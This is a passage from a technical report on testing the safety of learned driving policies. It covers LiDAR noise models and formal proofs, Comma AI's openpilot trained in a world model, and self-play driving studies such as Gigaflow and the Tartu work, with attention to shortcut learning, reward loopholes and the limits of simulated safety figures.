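The real figure for c3 is also uncertain. It matches a 2019 preprint by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, but the published version reports five safe runs in ten. If the published figure is correct, the noise models overstate this network's safety by 28 to 48 percentage points.

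The team had too little data to set any aside for testing, so it trained the classifiers on all 115 runs. The largest classifier predicted every ray correctly in every training scan, while the 5×100 version did so in 87% of them. But across the four networks in the table, safety figures from simulated drives using the largest classifier differed from the real ones by 15 points on average, compared with 12 for the 5×100 version.

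### What the second proof covers

Waite and colleagues proved that c2, with the filter and the 5×100 noise model, gets round the first corner from anywhere in a 20-centimetre starting range. The software checked 8,236 slices, which took an average of three hours each, or about 2.8 years of computing, though many of the checks ran in parallel.

The proof covers every starting position in that range, but only one pattern of faults for each position and heading. On a real drive, the same ray might return on one pass and disappear on the next. The team also found moments when c2 would steer fully in opposite directions on the real and modelled scans, although the average difference was small.

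A change in the corridor could make the noise model wrong without affecting the proof. Because the classifier uses the car's position, it learns where rays disappear in this corridor. If someone moves a reflective panel two metres, the model will delete the wrong rays. Moving a wall also changes the exact scan, which the team would have to recompute. Another scanner might lose different rays, or report a lost ray as zero instead of the maximum range, and the filter has never processed such a fault.

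An unexpected obstacle could be worse, because the filter learned to restore the scan of an empty corridor and the labelling rule counts any large difference from that scan as a fault. A person standing in the corridor would cause such a difference, so the filter might replace the distance to the person with the distance to the wall behind them. The study includes no obstacles that would test this.

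Waite and colleagues intend developers to train a new filter for each environment, which requires new recordings from each. They left a test on the real car to future work. By the rule of three, 60 crash-free runs with the filter would put the crash probability in that corridor below 5% at 95% confidence. Those runs would take seven minutes in total, at seven seconds each.

### Bounding the error instead of modelling it

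Some of the same researchers have since moved away from learned noise models. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) question whether generative models are valid substitutes for the real environment. Their method bounds the perception error and then proves safety for every error within that bound, so the faults can differ between runs without invalidating the proof.

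The limit comes from conformal prediction, a way of turning past errors into a bound on the next one. The tester records the largest perception error in each run and sorts these errors. With 99 runs, the 95th smallest is a 95% bound on the largest error in a new run. Because errors are larger in some places than in others, the team divides the possible states into regions and computes a bound for each. It then has to split the allowed 5% chance of exceeding a bound among the regions.

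The team tested the method on a simulated car that climbs a hill using camera images. They trained the perception network on sharp images but collected the calibration runs with blurred ones. With seven regions, the bounds held in 95.2% of 2,000 new blurred runs. The guarantee can therefore hold when conditions change between training and use, as long as the calibration runs come from the same distribution as use, which would not be the case in a new corridor.

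The original corridor recordings would not be enough for this method. A 95% bound needs at least 19 calibration runs, even with a single region, and all of them must use the controller that the proof is about. The recordings contain about ten runs per network. They also lack the car's true position, which the method needs.

### Training on the output of imperfect perception

Another remedy is to expose the policy to perception errors during training. *Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction* (Müller, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2018) splits the driving task between two networks. One labels each pixel of a camera image as road or not road, and the other uses these labels to choose points for the car to drive through. A conventional controller then steers the car towards them.

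CARLA can supply perfect road labels, but a policy trained on those would be unprepared for a real labelling network's mistakes. The team therefore trained the labelling network on real street photographs, ran it on CARLA's images, and trained the policy on its imperfect output. The team then used both networks, without further training, to drive a one-fifth-scale truck on clear, wet and snowy roads on two continents.

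This approach needs no separate noise model, because the mistakes come from the same network that the truck uses. It depends on the network making similar mistakes on rendered and real images. It also helps only with errors that arise after the sensor produces its data. The LiDAR reflections arise in the sensor itself, so clean simulated scans would not expose a perception network to them. The simulator would have to produce the reflections first, and Ivanov and colleagues' attempt at training with simulated faults failed.

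### Experts that see more than the policy

Even when a simulator's labels are exact, a policy can also learn the wrong behaviour if the expert it copies has information it lacks. In CARLA, the expert is usually a program that reads the positions and speeds of all road users directly from the simulator, while the policy has only its sensors. Suppose a pedestrian stands hidden behind a parked van in one of every 20 otherwise identical scenes, and the expert brakes only in that one. The policy receives the same image in all 20, so if training minimises the squared error, it learns to brake at a twentieth of the expert's strength in every scene.

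In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters by restricting the expert. The restricted expert ignores road users outside the policy's camera view and brakes for nearby visible hazards without relying on their exact speeds. It also drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room for oncoming traffic when turning.

The team trained the same policy on the same amount of data from each expert. On routes of about two kilometres, the driving score, which combines distance completed with penalties for infractions, rose from 22.5 out of 100 with the original expert's data to 34.1 with the other's. On routes of about 150 metres, it rose only from 83.6 to 84.9. Both experts scored 73 on the long routes, so by this measure the original expert's extra information made it a worse teacher without improving its own driving.

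The best version, which had further changes to the policy, more data and additional sensors, scored 62 on the long routes. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to compounding errors and the inability to recover after leaving the route. Restricting the expert also does little about distribution shift. On a separate benchmark with routes of about 12 kilometres, the improved policy scored 14.7 with the test town in its training data and 4.0 without it, while the original expert scored 58.5. The team has not yet tested the policy in closed loop on a real road.

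## A driver-assistance product trained in a learned simulator

Openpilot, the driver-assistance system that Norden and colleagues tested in 2019, now steers cars on public roads with a policy that Comma AI trained in a simulator learned from recordings. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built the simulator and what happened when about 500 users drove with the policy. A policy trained in an earlier simulator had learned to find the right steering command from flaws in the simulated images, which do not exist on a real road. The team also found that the policy with the lowest open-loop error was the worst at staying in its lane.

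Comma AI encountered compounding error in its first years. According to *Imitation Learning* (2023), a blog post about that period, an early network that copied human steering drove for about ten seconds before drifting to one side of the lane. The first openpilot therefore added a second network, which estimated where the lane lines were and corrected the steering. This helped, but lane lines have no clear definition, and a sensor can't measure them as it can a steering angle. The company wanted a policy that could recover from its own errors without a rule about lane lines, so it needed images of a car that was off course.

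### Shifting the camera in a recorded drive

Reprojection makes such images from ordinary recordings. Software estimates the distance to the surface at each pixel to place every visible point in space. It then computes where those points would appear to a camera somewhere else. If the camera moves half a metre to the left, a post five metres away shifts ten times as far across the image as one fifty metres away. These images let the policy drive in closed loop through real scenery.

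The other road users, however, keep doing what they did in the recording. If the policy swerves towards a car in the next lane, that car's driver does not react. This weakness is common. Popular traffic simulators either replay recorded movements or use simple rules, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026). Reprojection also gets reflections and headlights wrong at night, and it has to invent whatever the original camera did not capture.

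These errors grow with distance from the recorded position, so Goff and colleagues typically kept the simulated car within four metres of it. That leaves plenty of room for changes in steering but very little for changes in speed, because a car driving one metre per second faster than the recorded one reaches the limit in four seconds.

### A simulator that receives the end of the drive

Comma AI's world model generates each new image instead of shifting a recorded one. The main version in the paper has 500 million parameters, and the team trained it on 400,000 one-minute recordings, or about 6,700 hours of driving. It receives the past two seconds of images and car positions, plus the car's next position, and produces the next image by removing random noise in 15 steps. It then adds the new image to the past images and repeats the process, five times per simulated second.

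The simulator's errors can also compound, because a small flaw in one image can grow in the next. Goff and colleagues dealt with this much as developers deal with compounding error in policies. In 30% of the training examples, they added noise to the past images but labelled them as clean, so that the network learned to continue from imperfect images. They call this step essential.

The simulator must also supply the right action, because the recorded steering no longer applies once the simulated car leaves the recorded path. The team gave the world model one second from later in the same recording. The model plans a path from the car's current position to that later stretch of road, so if the car has drifted half a metre to the left, the path leads back. A separate model of the vehicle then computes the command that would make the car follow this path, and that command becomes the label.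 Without that later second, the planned paths did not bring the car back from a bad position.

Training resembles DAgger, with the planner in place of the human expert. On the road, the policy gets only the past two seconds.

This gives the planner information that the policy lacks, as with the all-seeing experts in CARLA. A recorded driver may change lanes for an exit that is not yet in view, and training on that label would teach the policy to leave its lane for no visible reason. Comma AI's training adds a signal before each lane change, and the same signal triggers a lane change when the product is in use.

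The recorded ending also affects the simulated surroundings. In one of the team's examples, a traffic light turns green to match a recording in which the car drives on. Such a run can't show what the policy would do if the light stayed red. This matters little for a policy that only steers, but more for one that also controls speed.

### Image flaws as a shortcut

The most serious problem with reprojection was that its image flaws revealed how far the simulated car had drifted. If the car drifts 30 centimetres to the left, for example, a strip of road that a parked van had hidden from the original camera comes into view, and the software fills it with a guess. At 60 centimetres the strip is wider. The correct steering command also depends on the drift, so the strip's width predicts the command well, and a policy can learn to steer by that width and largely ignore the road.

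Goff and colleagues found that their policy did exploit this connection, and they call this cheating or shortcut learning. Reinforcement learning can exploit loopholes in a reward for behaviour at traffic lights, but shortcut learning can happen without a reward function, in ordinary supervised learning, because the training algorithm uses whatever predicts the label.

A real camera produces no smear when the car drifts. A policy that depends on smears would therefore respond to every real image as if the car were on course, and it may not steer back. In the simulator, the same policy would recover from every deviation, so the simulated failure probability S(F) could be close to zero even while the car drifted out of its lane on the road. Held-out recordings would not expose the fault, because they go through the same software. The same-distribution assumption fails here in an unusually harmful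 way, because training pushes the policy towards the features that differ between simulator and road.

### Limiting what the policy receives

The policy consists of two networks. A feature extractor turns images into a list of numbers, and a smaller network turns two seconds of these numbers into a command. The team limited the extractor's output to about 700 bits by adding random noise to it during training. A noisy number can carry at most

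½ log₂(1 + signal power / noise power) bits

If signal and noise are equally strong, each number can carry half a bit, so 1,400 such numbers could carry 700 bits. For comparison, an uncompressed colour image at the world model's resolution takes about 786,000 bits.

The extractor learns to predict lane lines, road edges, the vehicle ahead and the car's future path. With so little capacity, it should encode whatever helps with those predictions and lose faint smears. But the limit can't guarantee this, because ten bits are enough to encode the car's sideways displacement. Measured to the nearest centimetre, within four metres to either side, that displacement has about 800 possible values. The paper does not compare policies with and without the limit, so it doesn't show how much the limit contributed.

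During training, the team also varied the steering delay, wind and car response simulated by the vehicle model, which turns commands into movement. Training therefore didn't assume that the car executes commands without noise. Pareigis and Maaß's PilotNet, trained with perfect steering, left its path when the wheels were misaligned. Comma AI has to handle such differences because it sells one system for hundreds of car models. The world model takes positions as input, not commands, so the team can change the simulated car without retraining the simulator.

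### The lowest error and the worst driving

The team compared three policies: one trained only on recordings, one trained with reprojection and one trained in the world model. It ran the closed-loop tests in MetaDrive, a hand-built simulator. This was a good choice because a policy that relied on flaws in its training simulator could not exploit them there. In the lane-centring tests, the car started slightly off position on straights and bends and had to settle into the position a human driver would take.

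| | Recordings only | Reprojection | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-centring tests passed | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Lane changes completed | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Average open-loop error | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

A developer choosing by open-loop error would have picked the policy that failed 19 of the 24 lane-centring tests. The world-model policy passed all 24, although its open-loop error was 9% higher. The perfect scores are still weak evidence about rare failures. Even if the 24 scenarios were a random sample of real situations, 24 passes would rule out only failure probabilities above about 12% at 95% confidence.

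The reversal fits an earlier and larger CARLA experiment that Codevilla, López and colleagues report in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*. They trained 45 models that differed in data, network design and training method, and tested them at several stages of training in a new town and new weather. Among the half with the lowest open-loop error, the correlation between squared steering error and the share of trips completed was only −0.39.

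Two of the models had similar average errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one. The model that crashed typically turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. A large error that lasts a second or two barely changes an average over hours of driving.

The correlation strengthened considerably, to −0.77, when Codevilla and colleagues added test images from two cameras that pointed 30 degrees to the left and right. Like ChauffeurNet's altered examples, these images resemble the view from a car that is off course. The choice of error measure also mattered. In twelve comparisons where only one aspect of training varied, squared error identified the best driver in six, and a measure that counts errors relative to the size of the expert's steering angle did so in ten.

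In *Unraveling the Effects of Synthetic Data on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) also consider open-loop scores increasingly inadequate, partly because models learn shortcuts from the car's own motion. In 2026, NVIDIA ran its Alpamayo 2 Super driving model in closed loop through 913 reconstructed scenes and found collisions that were not reflected in the model's open-loop scores.

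### 87,000 trips without a failure rate

Comma AI then gave both simulator-trained policies to openpilot users. Over about two months, 500 users made 47,047 trips with the reprojection policy and 40,026 with the world-model policy. The policies controlled only the steering, while a conventional cruise control system handled the speed using radar and detection of the vehicle ahead.

The system was on for 28% of driving time and 48% of the distance with the reprojection policy, and for 30% of the time and 52% of the distance with the world-model policy. People therefore found both policies useful enough to leave on for about half of their miles. Few learned simulators have produced a policy with that much real use.

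The share of distance engaged does not measure safety, because openpilot relies on a driver who watches the road and takes over when necessary. Suppose the car travels at 60 miles per hour, and the driver has to take over for ten seconds every 100 miles to keep it in its lane. These takeovers make up 0.17% of the driving time. If the policy became ten times as dangerous, so that the driver had to take over ten times as often, they would make up 1.7%. The share of time engaged would hardly change, and there might still be no crashes.

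Drivers also decide where to switch the system on. The shares of time and distance imply that the cars travelled about two and a half times as fast with openpilot on as with it off, so most of the engaged miles were probably on highways and other fast roads, where steering is easier. Drivers who trust the system too much would also raise the engagement figure.

The paper also does not explain how trips were divided between the two policies, so the small difference in engagement could come from different drivers or routes. To estimate risk, Comma AI would need the number of times drivers had to prevent a crash, the miles driven, and the types of road. The paper uses engagement as its main measure because drivers of such a system are expected to take over at times. That is reasonable for judging a convenience product, but engagement leaves the real failure probability R(F) unknown, with or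 without the driver.

### Deviations that came out too small

On average over 1,500 runs, the car in the world model's generated images moved sideways less than commanded. The team commanded a smooth shift of half a metre to the left or right over five seconds, and a separate network estimated the car's movement from the images. That network has its own error, typically 16 centimetres for the position of lane lines. Averaging removes the random part of that error but not a consistent tendency to underestimate the movement.

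The paper shows the shortfall only as a curve, but if it were 20%, for example, a commanded shift of 50 centimetres would look like 40. The policy trains on a narrower range of views than the list of simulated positions suggests, which matters because the simulator was meant to supply off-course views. If the labels match the commanded positions, the policy also learns to correct by 50 centimetres when it sees a shift of 40, and could steer too sharply on the road.

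A closed-loop test in the same world model could hide a lane departure. In the lane with 85 centimetres to spare on each side, the images would show that the car had moved only 68 centimetres towards the line when it had already reached it. Reprojection, by contrast, produces the commanded displacement exactly, but its images get worse as the displacement grows.

### What openpilot uses now

Comma AI replaced reprojection in stages. *openpilot 0.10* introduced the new training architecture in 2025. It took target actions from the world model but still trained on reprojected images. The release post *openpilot 0.11* describes the first version trained on both images and plans from the world model. That version came out on 17 March 2026, according to the profile *comma.ai openpilot*. The company's home page, *make driving chill*, lists 0.11.2, from 23 October 2026, as the latest release and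 reports more than 30,000 cars and 414 million miles in total. This mileage can't be turned into a crash rate without a matching count of crashes.

The world model now has two billion parameters and is trained on 2.5 million minutes of recordings, about six times as much driving as in the paper. The learned policy can now control speed as well as steering, in what Comma AI calls Experimental mode. The company says earlier versions did not reliably settle at a sensible highway speed because the range of reprojection was limited. The old simulator could hardly simulate a car going much too slowly.

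The generated images also follow commands better than before. The company now uses classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the command's influence on the image, and its plots show a smaller gap between commanded and measured movement. It has not published the remaining error in centimetres.

One change made the training less varied. The company used to start some simulated drives with the car already off course, but *openpilot 0.10.3* explains that the random disturbances now have to start at zero for the world model to work. This is probably because each simulated drive continues real images of a well-driven car. With disturbances starting at zero, every deviation must develop within the simulated stretch, which lasts at most seven seconds.

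Comma AI expects the shortcut problem to disappear. *openpilot 0.11* argues that a policy won't use shortcuts as long as it is smaller than the simulator, and that more data and computing power will make the simulator's images more faithful. More faithful images could plausibly help, since a flaw that no longer exists can't serve as a shortcut. The claim about size is doubtful. A small network can't reproduce everything a large simulator does, but it needs to detect only one flaw to use a shortcut, and ten bits were enough to describe the displacement. The company gives no measurement of shortcut use in the new simulator.

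### Other policies trained in driving world models

Reinforcement learning makes the problem harder, because the algorithm searches for actions that score well. The survey *World Models* (2026) warns that if the learned model is inaccurate in the situations the policy reaches, training can produce behaviour that works only inside the model. For example, a real car that brakes late hits the one in front, but a world model trained on few recordings of collisions might generate a vehicle ahead that slides out of the way, so the policy would not be penalised for braking late.

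*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes an attempt to fill that gap in the data by adding about 78,000 examples of crashes, near misses and other rare events from hand-built simulators, video generators and public footage. These make up well under 1% of the training examples. During reinforcement learning, the simulator also detects collisions from the vehicles' positions on a map rather than from the generated images, so a strange image alone can't make it miss a crash.

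Xiaomi's team then tested the trained policy in 1,000 scenes that it had not used in training. The policy collided in 4 of them (0.4%), compared with 12 (1.2%) for the better of two policies trained without the world model. If both policies were equally safe, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The larger problem is that the world model used in training also generated the test scenes. A policy that had learned to exploit the world model's errors would do well in this test too, so the result supports a lower S(F) but not a lower R(F).

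The same report contains one of the few comparisons with real cars. Xiaomi ran six versions of its driving policy in the simulator and on the road, and the simulator ranked them in the same order as the road tests for dangerous lane changes (correlation −0.88) and late braking (−0.84). The report does not explain the minus signs, which would make sense if one measure counts successes and the other failures. With only six versions, the 95% interval for the strength of the weaker correlation runs from about 0.1 to 0.98. A correct ranking also does not show how often any version fails.

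Other developers try to keep the policy where the model is reliable. *DreamerAD* (2026) restricts the policy to a fixed set of physically plausible paths during training to prevent the world model from producing unrealistic scenes. This removes many opportunities to exploit the model's errors, but the policy also loses practice in unusual positions that it may later have to recover from.

In *Crisp-Drive*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) focus on how prediction errors build up, making long imagined drives less reliable for training. Their model corrects each prediction using several earlier ones. They tested the policy on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA, where it completed 63.21% of the routes successfully, about ten percentage points more than the best competing world-model method. This is better evidence than a test inside the world model, because a driving strategy that works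 only in the imagined drives would fail in CARLA. The remaining failures may have other causes, and the only real-world trial used a low-speed automated guided vehicle.

*X-World 1.6* (2026) provides even less evidence from the road. Its developers trained a policy in their world model from start to finish, and internal road testers reported that it drove better, but the paper gives no numbers for the improvement.

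## Driving policies trained against copies of themselves

In self-play, the learning policy drives every car in the simulator, so the traffic reacts, unlike the recorded traffic in Comma AI's reprojected drives. The traffic improves as the policy does, and nobody has to record human drivers or write rules for the other cars.

In 2025, a team at Apple reported that a policy trained this way averaged over three million simulated kilometres between incidents. But the other cars in that test were all cautious copies of the same policy, and each received the exact positions of its neighbours. Policies that a team in Estonia trained by a similar method scored about 30 out of 100 on routes where Apple's policy had scored 93. Some of the gap came from dangerous driving and some from differences between simulators.

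### How Gigaflow works

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator called Gigaflow. It runs 38,400 worlds in parallel on eight graphics processors, with up to 150 road users in each. Every road user has to reach a series of points on the map, and the same neural network controls them all. A full training run takes less than ten days and covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving.

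If all the copies behaved identically, the policy would learn to expect its own habits from everyone else. The simulator therefore gives each road user its own reward. A collision, for example, costs

a + 0.1 × speed in metres per second

where a is a random number between 0 and 3. A driver with a near 0 has little reason to avoid a slow collision. Other random weights determine how much a driver cares about red lights, comfort or staying in its lane. The network receives the weights of the vehicle it is driving but not those of the others, so it has to cope with drivers whose priorities it doesn't know.

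Gigaflow also randomizes:

- the size of each road user, from a pedestrian to a large van, and its response to throttle and steering
- the maps, which are stretched, sheared and mirrored versions of eight synthetic CARLA towns
- the traffic lights, which change at random intervals and are sometimes missing or switched off
- driver errors, with up to 5% of road users occasionally failing to see other vehicles and up to 10% braking sharply for no reason.

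The training also adds noise to the vehicles' movements and hides part of the map from the network. This partly relaxes the noise-free assumption, although the training doesn't simulate a camera or any other sensor.

The finished policy beat specialised systems on three outside benchmarks, in traffic it had not trained against. On nuPlan, which builds its scenes from real recordings, it scored 93.8, compared with 92.2 for the best earlier system. Self-play can produce a capable driving policy without human examples.

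### Three million kilometres between incidents

The team measured the distance between incidents in Gigaflow itself, under easier conditions than in training. It removed the noise from the vehicles' movements and the variation in the traffic lights, put 50 vehicles in each world, and gave them all the largest collision penalty. The network made 15 decisions per second instead of about three, and its observations showed vehicles as 10 centimetres larger on each side, which encouraged it to leave a margin.

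So the test assumed noise-free data, although training had partly dropped that assumption. The same-distribution assumption was almost guaranteed to hold, because the policy under test also drove the surrounding traffic. No driver in the test had a reward that encouraged collisions or made it indifferent to them.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mention two human crash rates for reference. US drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, while a study of ride-hailing in San Francisco found as many as one crash per 24,800 kilometres. The conditions behind the simulated and national figures differ in several ways:

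| | Gigaflow test | US police-reported crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Other road users | Cautious copies of the policy | People, some of them drunk, distracted or in a hurry |
| Roads | Synthetic towns without weather | All public roads in all weather |
| Speed | At most 72 km/h | Up to motorway speeds |
| Information | Exact positions and speeds of up to 40 nearby vehicles | Whatever the driver notices |
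| Incident | Any collision or departure from the road | A crash that the police recorded |

The definition of an incident is stricter for the policy than for human drivers, because a light scrape counts in Gigaflow but may never be reported to the police. However, the policy has much easier traffic and information to deal with. The effect of speed is harder to judge, because three million kilometres in 17.5 years of continuous driving averages about 20 kilometres per hour, which is slow, but town streets have more junctions than motorways.

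The simulated distance is 3.6 times the national figure and about 120 times the San Francisco one. Neither ratio shows how the policy would compare with a person on the same road, since the human figures themselves differ by a factor of 33 depending on where and how researchers count crashes.

Another result in the paper better indicates how much the distance depends on the traffic. In the Waymax benchmark, other vehicles follow paths human drivers took, at speeds set by a formula. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 eight-second scenes. The team reviewed them all and judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, a simulated vehicle drove into the policy's car or the scene began with a collision already under way.

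Those scenes total 98 hours of driving, with one avoidable at-fault collision per 20 hours. In self-play, the average was one incident of any kind per 153,000 hours, nearly 8,000 times as long. The 20-hour figure doesn't estimate the collision rate on real roads either, because the scenes include many difficult interactions and the formula sometimes makes vehicles behave unreasonably. But the gap is far too large for anyone to apply the self-play figure to other traffic.

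Rare surprises could cause most real crashes, as unfamiliar trips do in the first worked example. If a human driver did something none of the copies would do once every 10,000 kilometres, and the policy crashed in one in ten of these encounters, it would crash about once per 97,000 kilometres overall.

At such low failure rates, bugs in the simulator also matter. Gaps of less than a millimetre between lanes in the map files made some cars count as off the road. The team watched videos of incidents and fixed the bugs that had caused false ones. This method cannot find a bug that hides a real collision, because no incident is recorded. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that claims about the physical world must wait for work on transferring the policy to real vehicles.

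### The Tartu study

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen hope to deploy a self-play policy on a real car in Tartu, Estonia, so for *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (August 2026) they trained on a detailed map of the city with 436 kilometres of lanes. Each training episode took place in a 200-metre square, where the policy controlled 32 vehicles among stationary cars and pedestrians on fixed paths.

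The reward resembles Gigaflow's. With v as the speed in metres per second, its main terms are:

- plus 0.25 for reaching a waypoint
- minus a × (1 + 0.1v) for hitting a vehicle
- minus b × (1 + 0.1v) for hitting the edge of the road
- minus c for crossing the stop line at a red light.

The weights a, b and c are random numbers between 0 and 1. Smaller terms reward driving in the middle of the lane and in the right direction, and penalise harsh acceleration. The reward has no penalty for ignoring stop signs, because the map does not distinguish them from the much more common yield signs.

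In early experiments, cars took sharp bends at impossible speeds. The team therefore gave each vehicle a friction coefficient μ between 0.7 and 1.3 and hid its value from the policy. A car can follow a bend of radius r only if

v² / r ≤ μg

where g is 9.81 m/s². On a bend with a 20-metre radius, the limit is 42 kilometres per hour at the lowest friction and 57 at the highest. A policy that doesn't know μ has to allow for the lower limit. Even that is optimistic for Tartu, where winter brings snow and ice. The J-turn study used 0.6 just for rain.

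The simulator also multiplies every steering and acceleration command by hidden factors, or gains, between 0.9 and 1.1. A command for 10 degrees might turn the wheels 9 or 11 degrees, so the policy has to correct its steering according to where the car goes. Gigaflow also varies how vehicles respond, but it gives the policy that information. Without the hidden gains, the Tartu policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. Even to move between two simulators, the policies had to be trained without the assumption that cars execute commands exactly.

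The team trained two small networks, one with a memory and one a transformer that receives only the current situation, and tested both on three sets of CARLA routes.

| | Network with memory | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score, CARLA Leaderboard | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| Route completed, CARLA Leaderboard | 56% | 84% | 97% |
| Driving score, LAV | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| Driving score, Longest6 | 18 | 23 | 92 |

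Across the three sets of routes, the Tartu transformer collided with vehicles and pedestrians about as often as Gigaflow's policy did. It lost most of its points in other ways, so these scores do not mean that the Tartu policies crashed several times as often.

### Red lights and a gap in the rules

Sisask and colleagues examined 110 red-light violations by the transformer. In about 84% of them, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. The training simulator penalises a car only for touching the line while the light is red. CARLA also counts a violation if the car is past the line but not yet fully inside the junction. In those cases, the policy's behaviour was consistent with the rule it was trained on, and stopping beyond the line would not necessarily have been safer.

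The other 16%, or about 18 violations, were dangerous. In the training simulator, a stop line spans only the lane that enters the junction. The policy had learned to swerve into the oncoming lane, drive around the end of the line and enter the junction on red without a penalty.

The reward gives this detour a small penalty. With the weights from the test, the penalty for crossing a red line is 1 point. The penalty for driving against the direction of the lane is about 0.025 points per tenth of a second, or about half a point for two seconds on the wrong side.

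None of the 110 cases was a violation under the training simulator's rule. A test in that simulator could therefore have shown a perfect record at red lights, no matter how many runs it included. The simulator applied its rule correctly, but the rule did not describe what the developers wanted, as with the reward that led a car over a curb in Osiński and colleagues' work.

The two causes need different remedies. Matching CARLA's definition would raise the score without making the policy much safer. Closing the loophole requires a penalty for driving through the junction on red, whichever lane the car came from, which the Tartu team proposes. But a policy trained with such a loophole won't necessarily exploit it. Gigaflow's policy committed almost no red-light violations in CARLA, although its training rule seems to have been very similar, and the Tartu team cannot explain why.

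The stop-sign violations were similarly mixed. In 62% of the 117 that the team watched, the policy had no other vehicle to deal with. In 24%, the policy gave way but stopped before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

Distribution shift probably also lowered the scores. The policies sometimes stopped midway through tight turns that they had room to complete, which the team attributes to unfamiliar roads. Gigaflow had trained on altered versions of CARLA's own maps, which may explain part of its lead. Its network was also about ten times as large and trained on 9,500 years of driving, compared with 57 for the Tartu transformer and 630 for the network with memory.

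### Habits that only the copies share

Some failures came from self-play. When the policy pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming car, both cars braked and neither gave way, so the policy remained stuck. Copies of the policy can learn together how to resolve such a standoff, but CARLA's vehicles had not learned to do so.

The team also staged 63 encounters on the Tartu map between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. The policy drove both cars, and they never collided. But in 59% of the encounters, the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the stop line from the policy changed who gave way in only one encounter.

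This works as long as both drivers share the habit. A person on the main road would expect the other car to wait. The policy might still brake in time, but the 63 clean runs do not test that. They show how two copies interact and provide little evidence about mixed traffic.

Pedestrians would also find the policy hard to predict. It stopped for 39% of those waiting at a crosswalk. When someone was already crossing, it drove in front of them 15% of the time and usually passed behind them instead of stopping.

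The training data also show how much safety depends on the other driver. At least one vehicle had a collision weight below 0.1 in 49% of collisions, compared with only about 19% of random pairs. When one vehicle's weight was that low, the other's made little difference. Gigaflow's three-million-kilometre test excluded such careless drivers.

### Anchoring the policy to human driving

If several driving habits avoid collisions equally well, self-play can settle on any of them. *SPACeR* (2025) describes a way to favour the one human drivers use. A separate model, trained on recordings of real traffic, predicts what a person would do, and the policy gets extra reward for behaving similarly.

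*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) compares *SPACeR* with plain self-play on a test that scores how closely simulated vehicles match recorded ones over eight seconds. *SPACeR* raised the realism score from 0.710 to 0.741 out of 1 and cut the distance from the recorded paths from 12.7 to 4.1 metres, but the collision rate fell only from 3.8% to 3.6%. The most realistic method in the comparison, which learned directly from recordings, scored 0.766 but collided in 6.0% of cases. Human-like driving should make a policy easier for people to predict, but crashes still need to be measured separately.

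A small amount of human data can help when the simulator has few maps. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained policies on 100 maps and tested them among vehicles controlled by a formula. Adding 30 minutes of human driving reduced the at-fault collision rate from 28.9% to 16.8%, while adding three hours reduced it only to 21.8%. Using 10,000 maps and no human data reduced it to 3.2%. With 50,000 maps it was 3.8%, so the benefit of extra maps had levelled off.

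### Adding road users that are not copies

Applied Intuition's simulator TerraZero widens the training distribution without human demonstrations. Wu and colleagues take road layouts from real recordings and synthetic towns and add generated hazards, including construction zones, crashed vehicles, jaywalking pedestrians, and cars that follow fixed rules instead of the learned policy. The rule-based cars keep the policy from relying entirely on other cars driving as it does.

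The resulting policy scored 94.2 on the standard nuPlan test, slightly above Gigaflow's 93.8. On InterPlan, a benchmark of unusual situations such as accident sites and blocked lanes, it scored 70.9, compared with 63.7 for the best earlier system. On the realism test for vehicles, it scored 0.740, almost matching *SPACeR*, with a collision rate of only 0.6%. It was less realistic than *SPACeR* for pedestrians and cyclists.

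Generating rare hazards clearly helped, but the InterPlan result doesn't show how the policy copes with hazards nobody thought of, because construction zones, crashed vehicles and jaywalkers appear in both its training and the benchmark. Even so, its score for avoiding at-fault collisions fell from 99.0 on the standard scenes to 95.5 on a larger set of InterPlan scenes. A safety figure for this policy would depend on how often such scenes occur on the road.

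TerraZero also supplies exact positions by default, since Wu and colleagues leave its optional noise model for observations switched off. The Tartu team thinks its own policies must be trained with hidden objects and detection errors before they can work on a real car.

### Replacing exact positions with camera images

Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, bring self-play to policies that drive from camera images. Rendering realistic images for billions of steps would be too slow, so their simulator, Gigapixel, draws vehicles and pedestrians as plain boxes. Training has three stages:

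1. A small teacher policy learns by self-play from exact positions.
2. A larger student policy receives the box images and drives every car. The teacher shows it what path to take from each situation it gets into, as the expert does in DAgger.
3. The developers retrain only the part of the student that interprets images, using matched pairs of real and simulated views. The part that plans the path stays the same.

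The third stage addresses the change from boxes to real images. If the retrained part produces the same internal description for a real street as it did for the boxes, the planning skills carry over. Any errors in that description reach a planner that learned from clean images. The teacher could also base its path on a vehicle the student's camera cannot see, which would recreate the problem Nguyen and colleagues measured in CARLA.

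Rowe and colleagues tested the student in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator. It scored 38.5 out of 100 on average, while the same type of network trained on human driving scored 35.7. The student was far better on medium-difficulty scenes (51.9 against 34.6) but worse on the easy ones (67.4 against 73.3) and the most extreme ones (21.6 against 32.5). These results show that self-play can compete with human demonstrations when the policy has to use images, but both averages are far too low to support a claim of safe driving.

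### Training against hostile drivers

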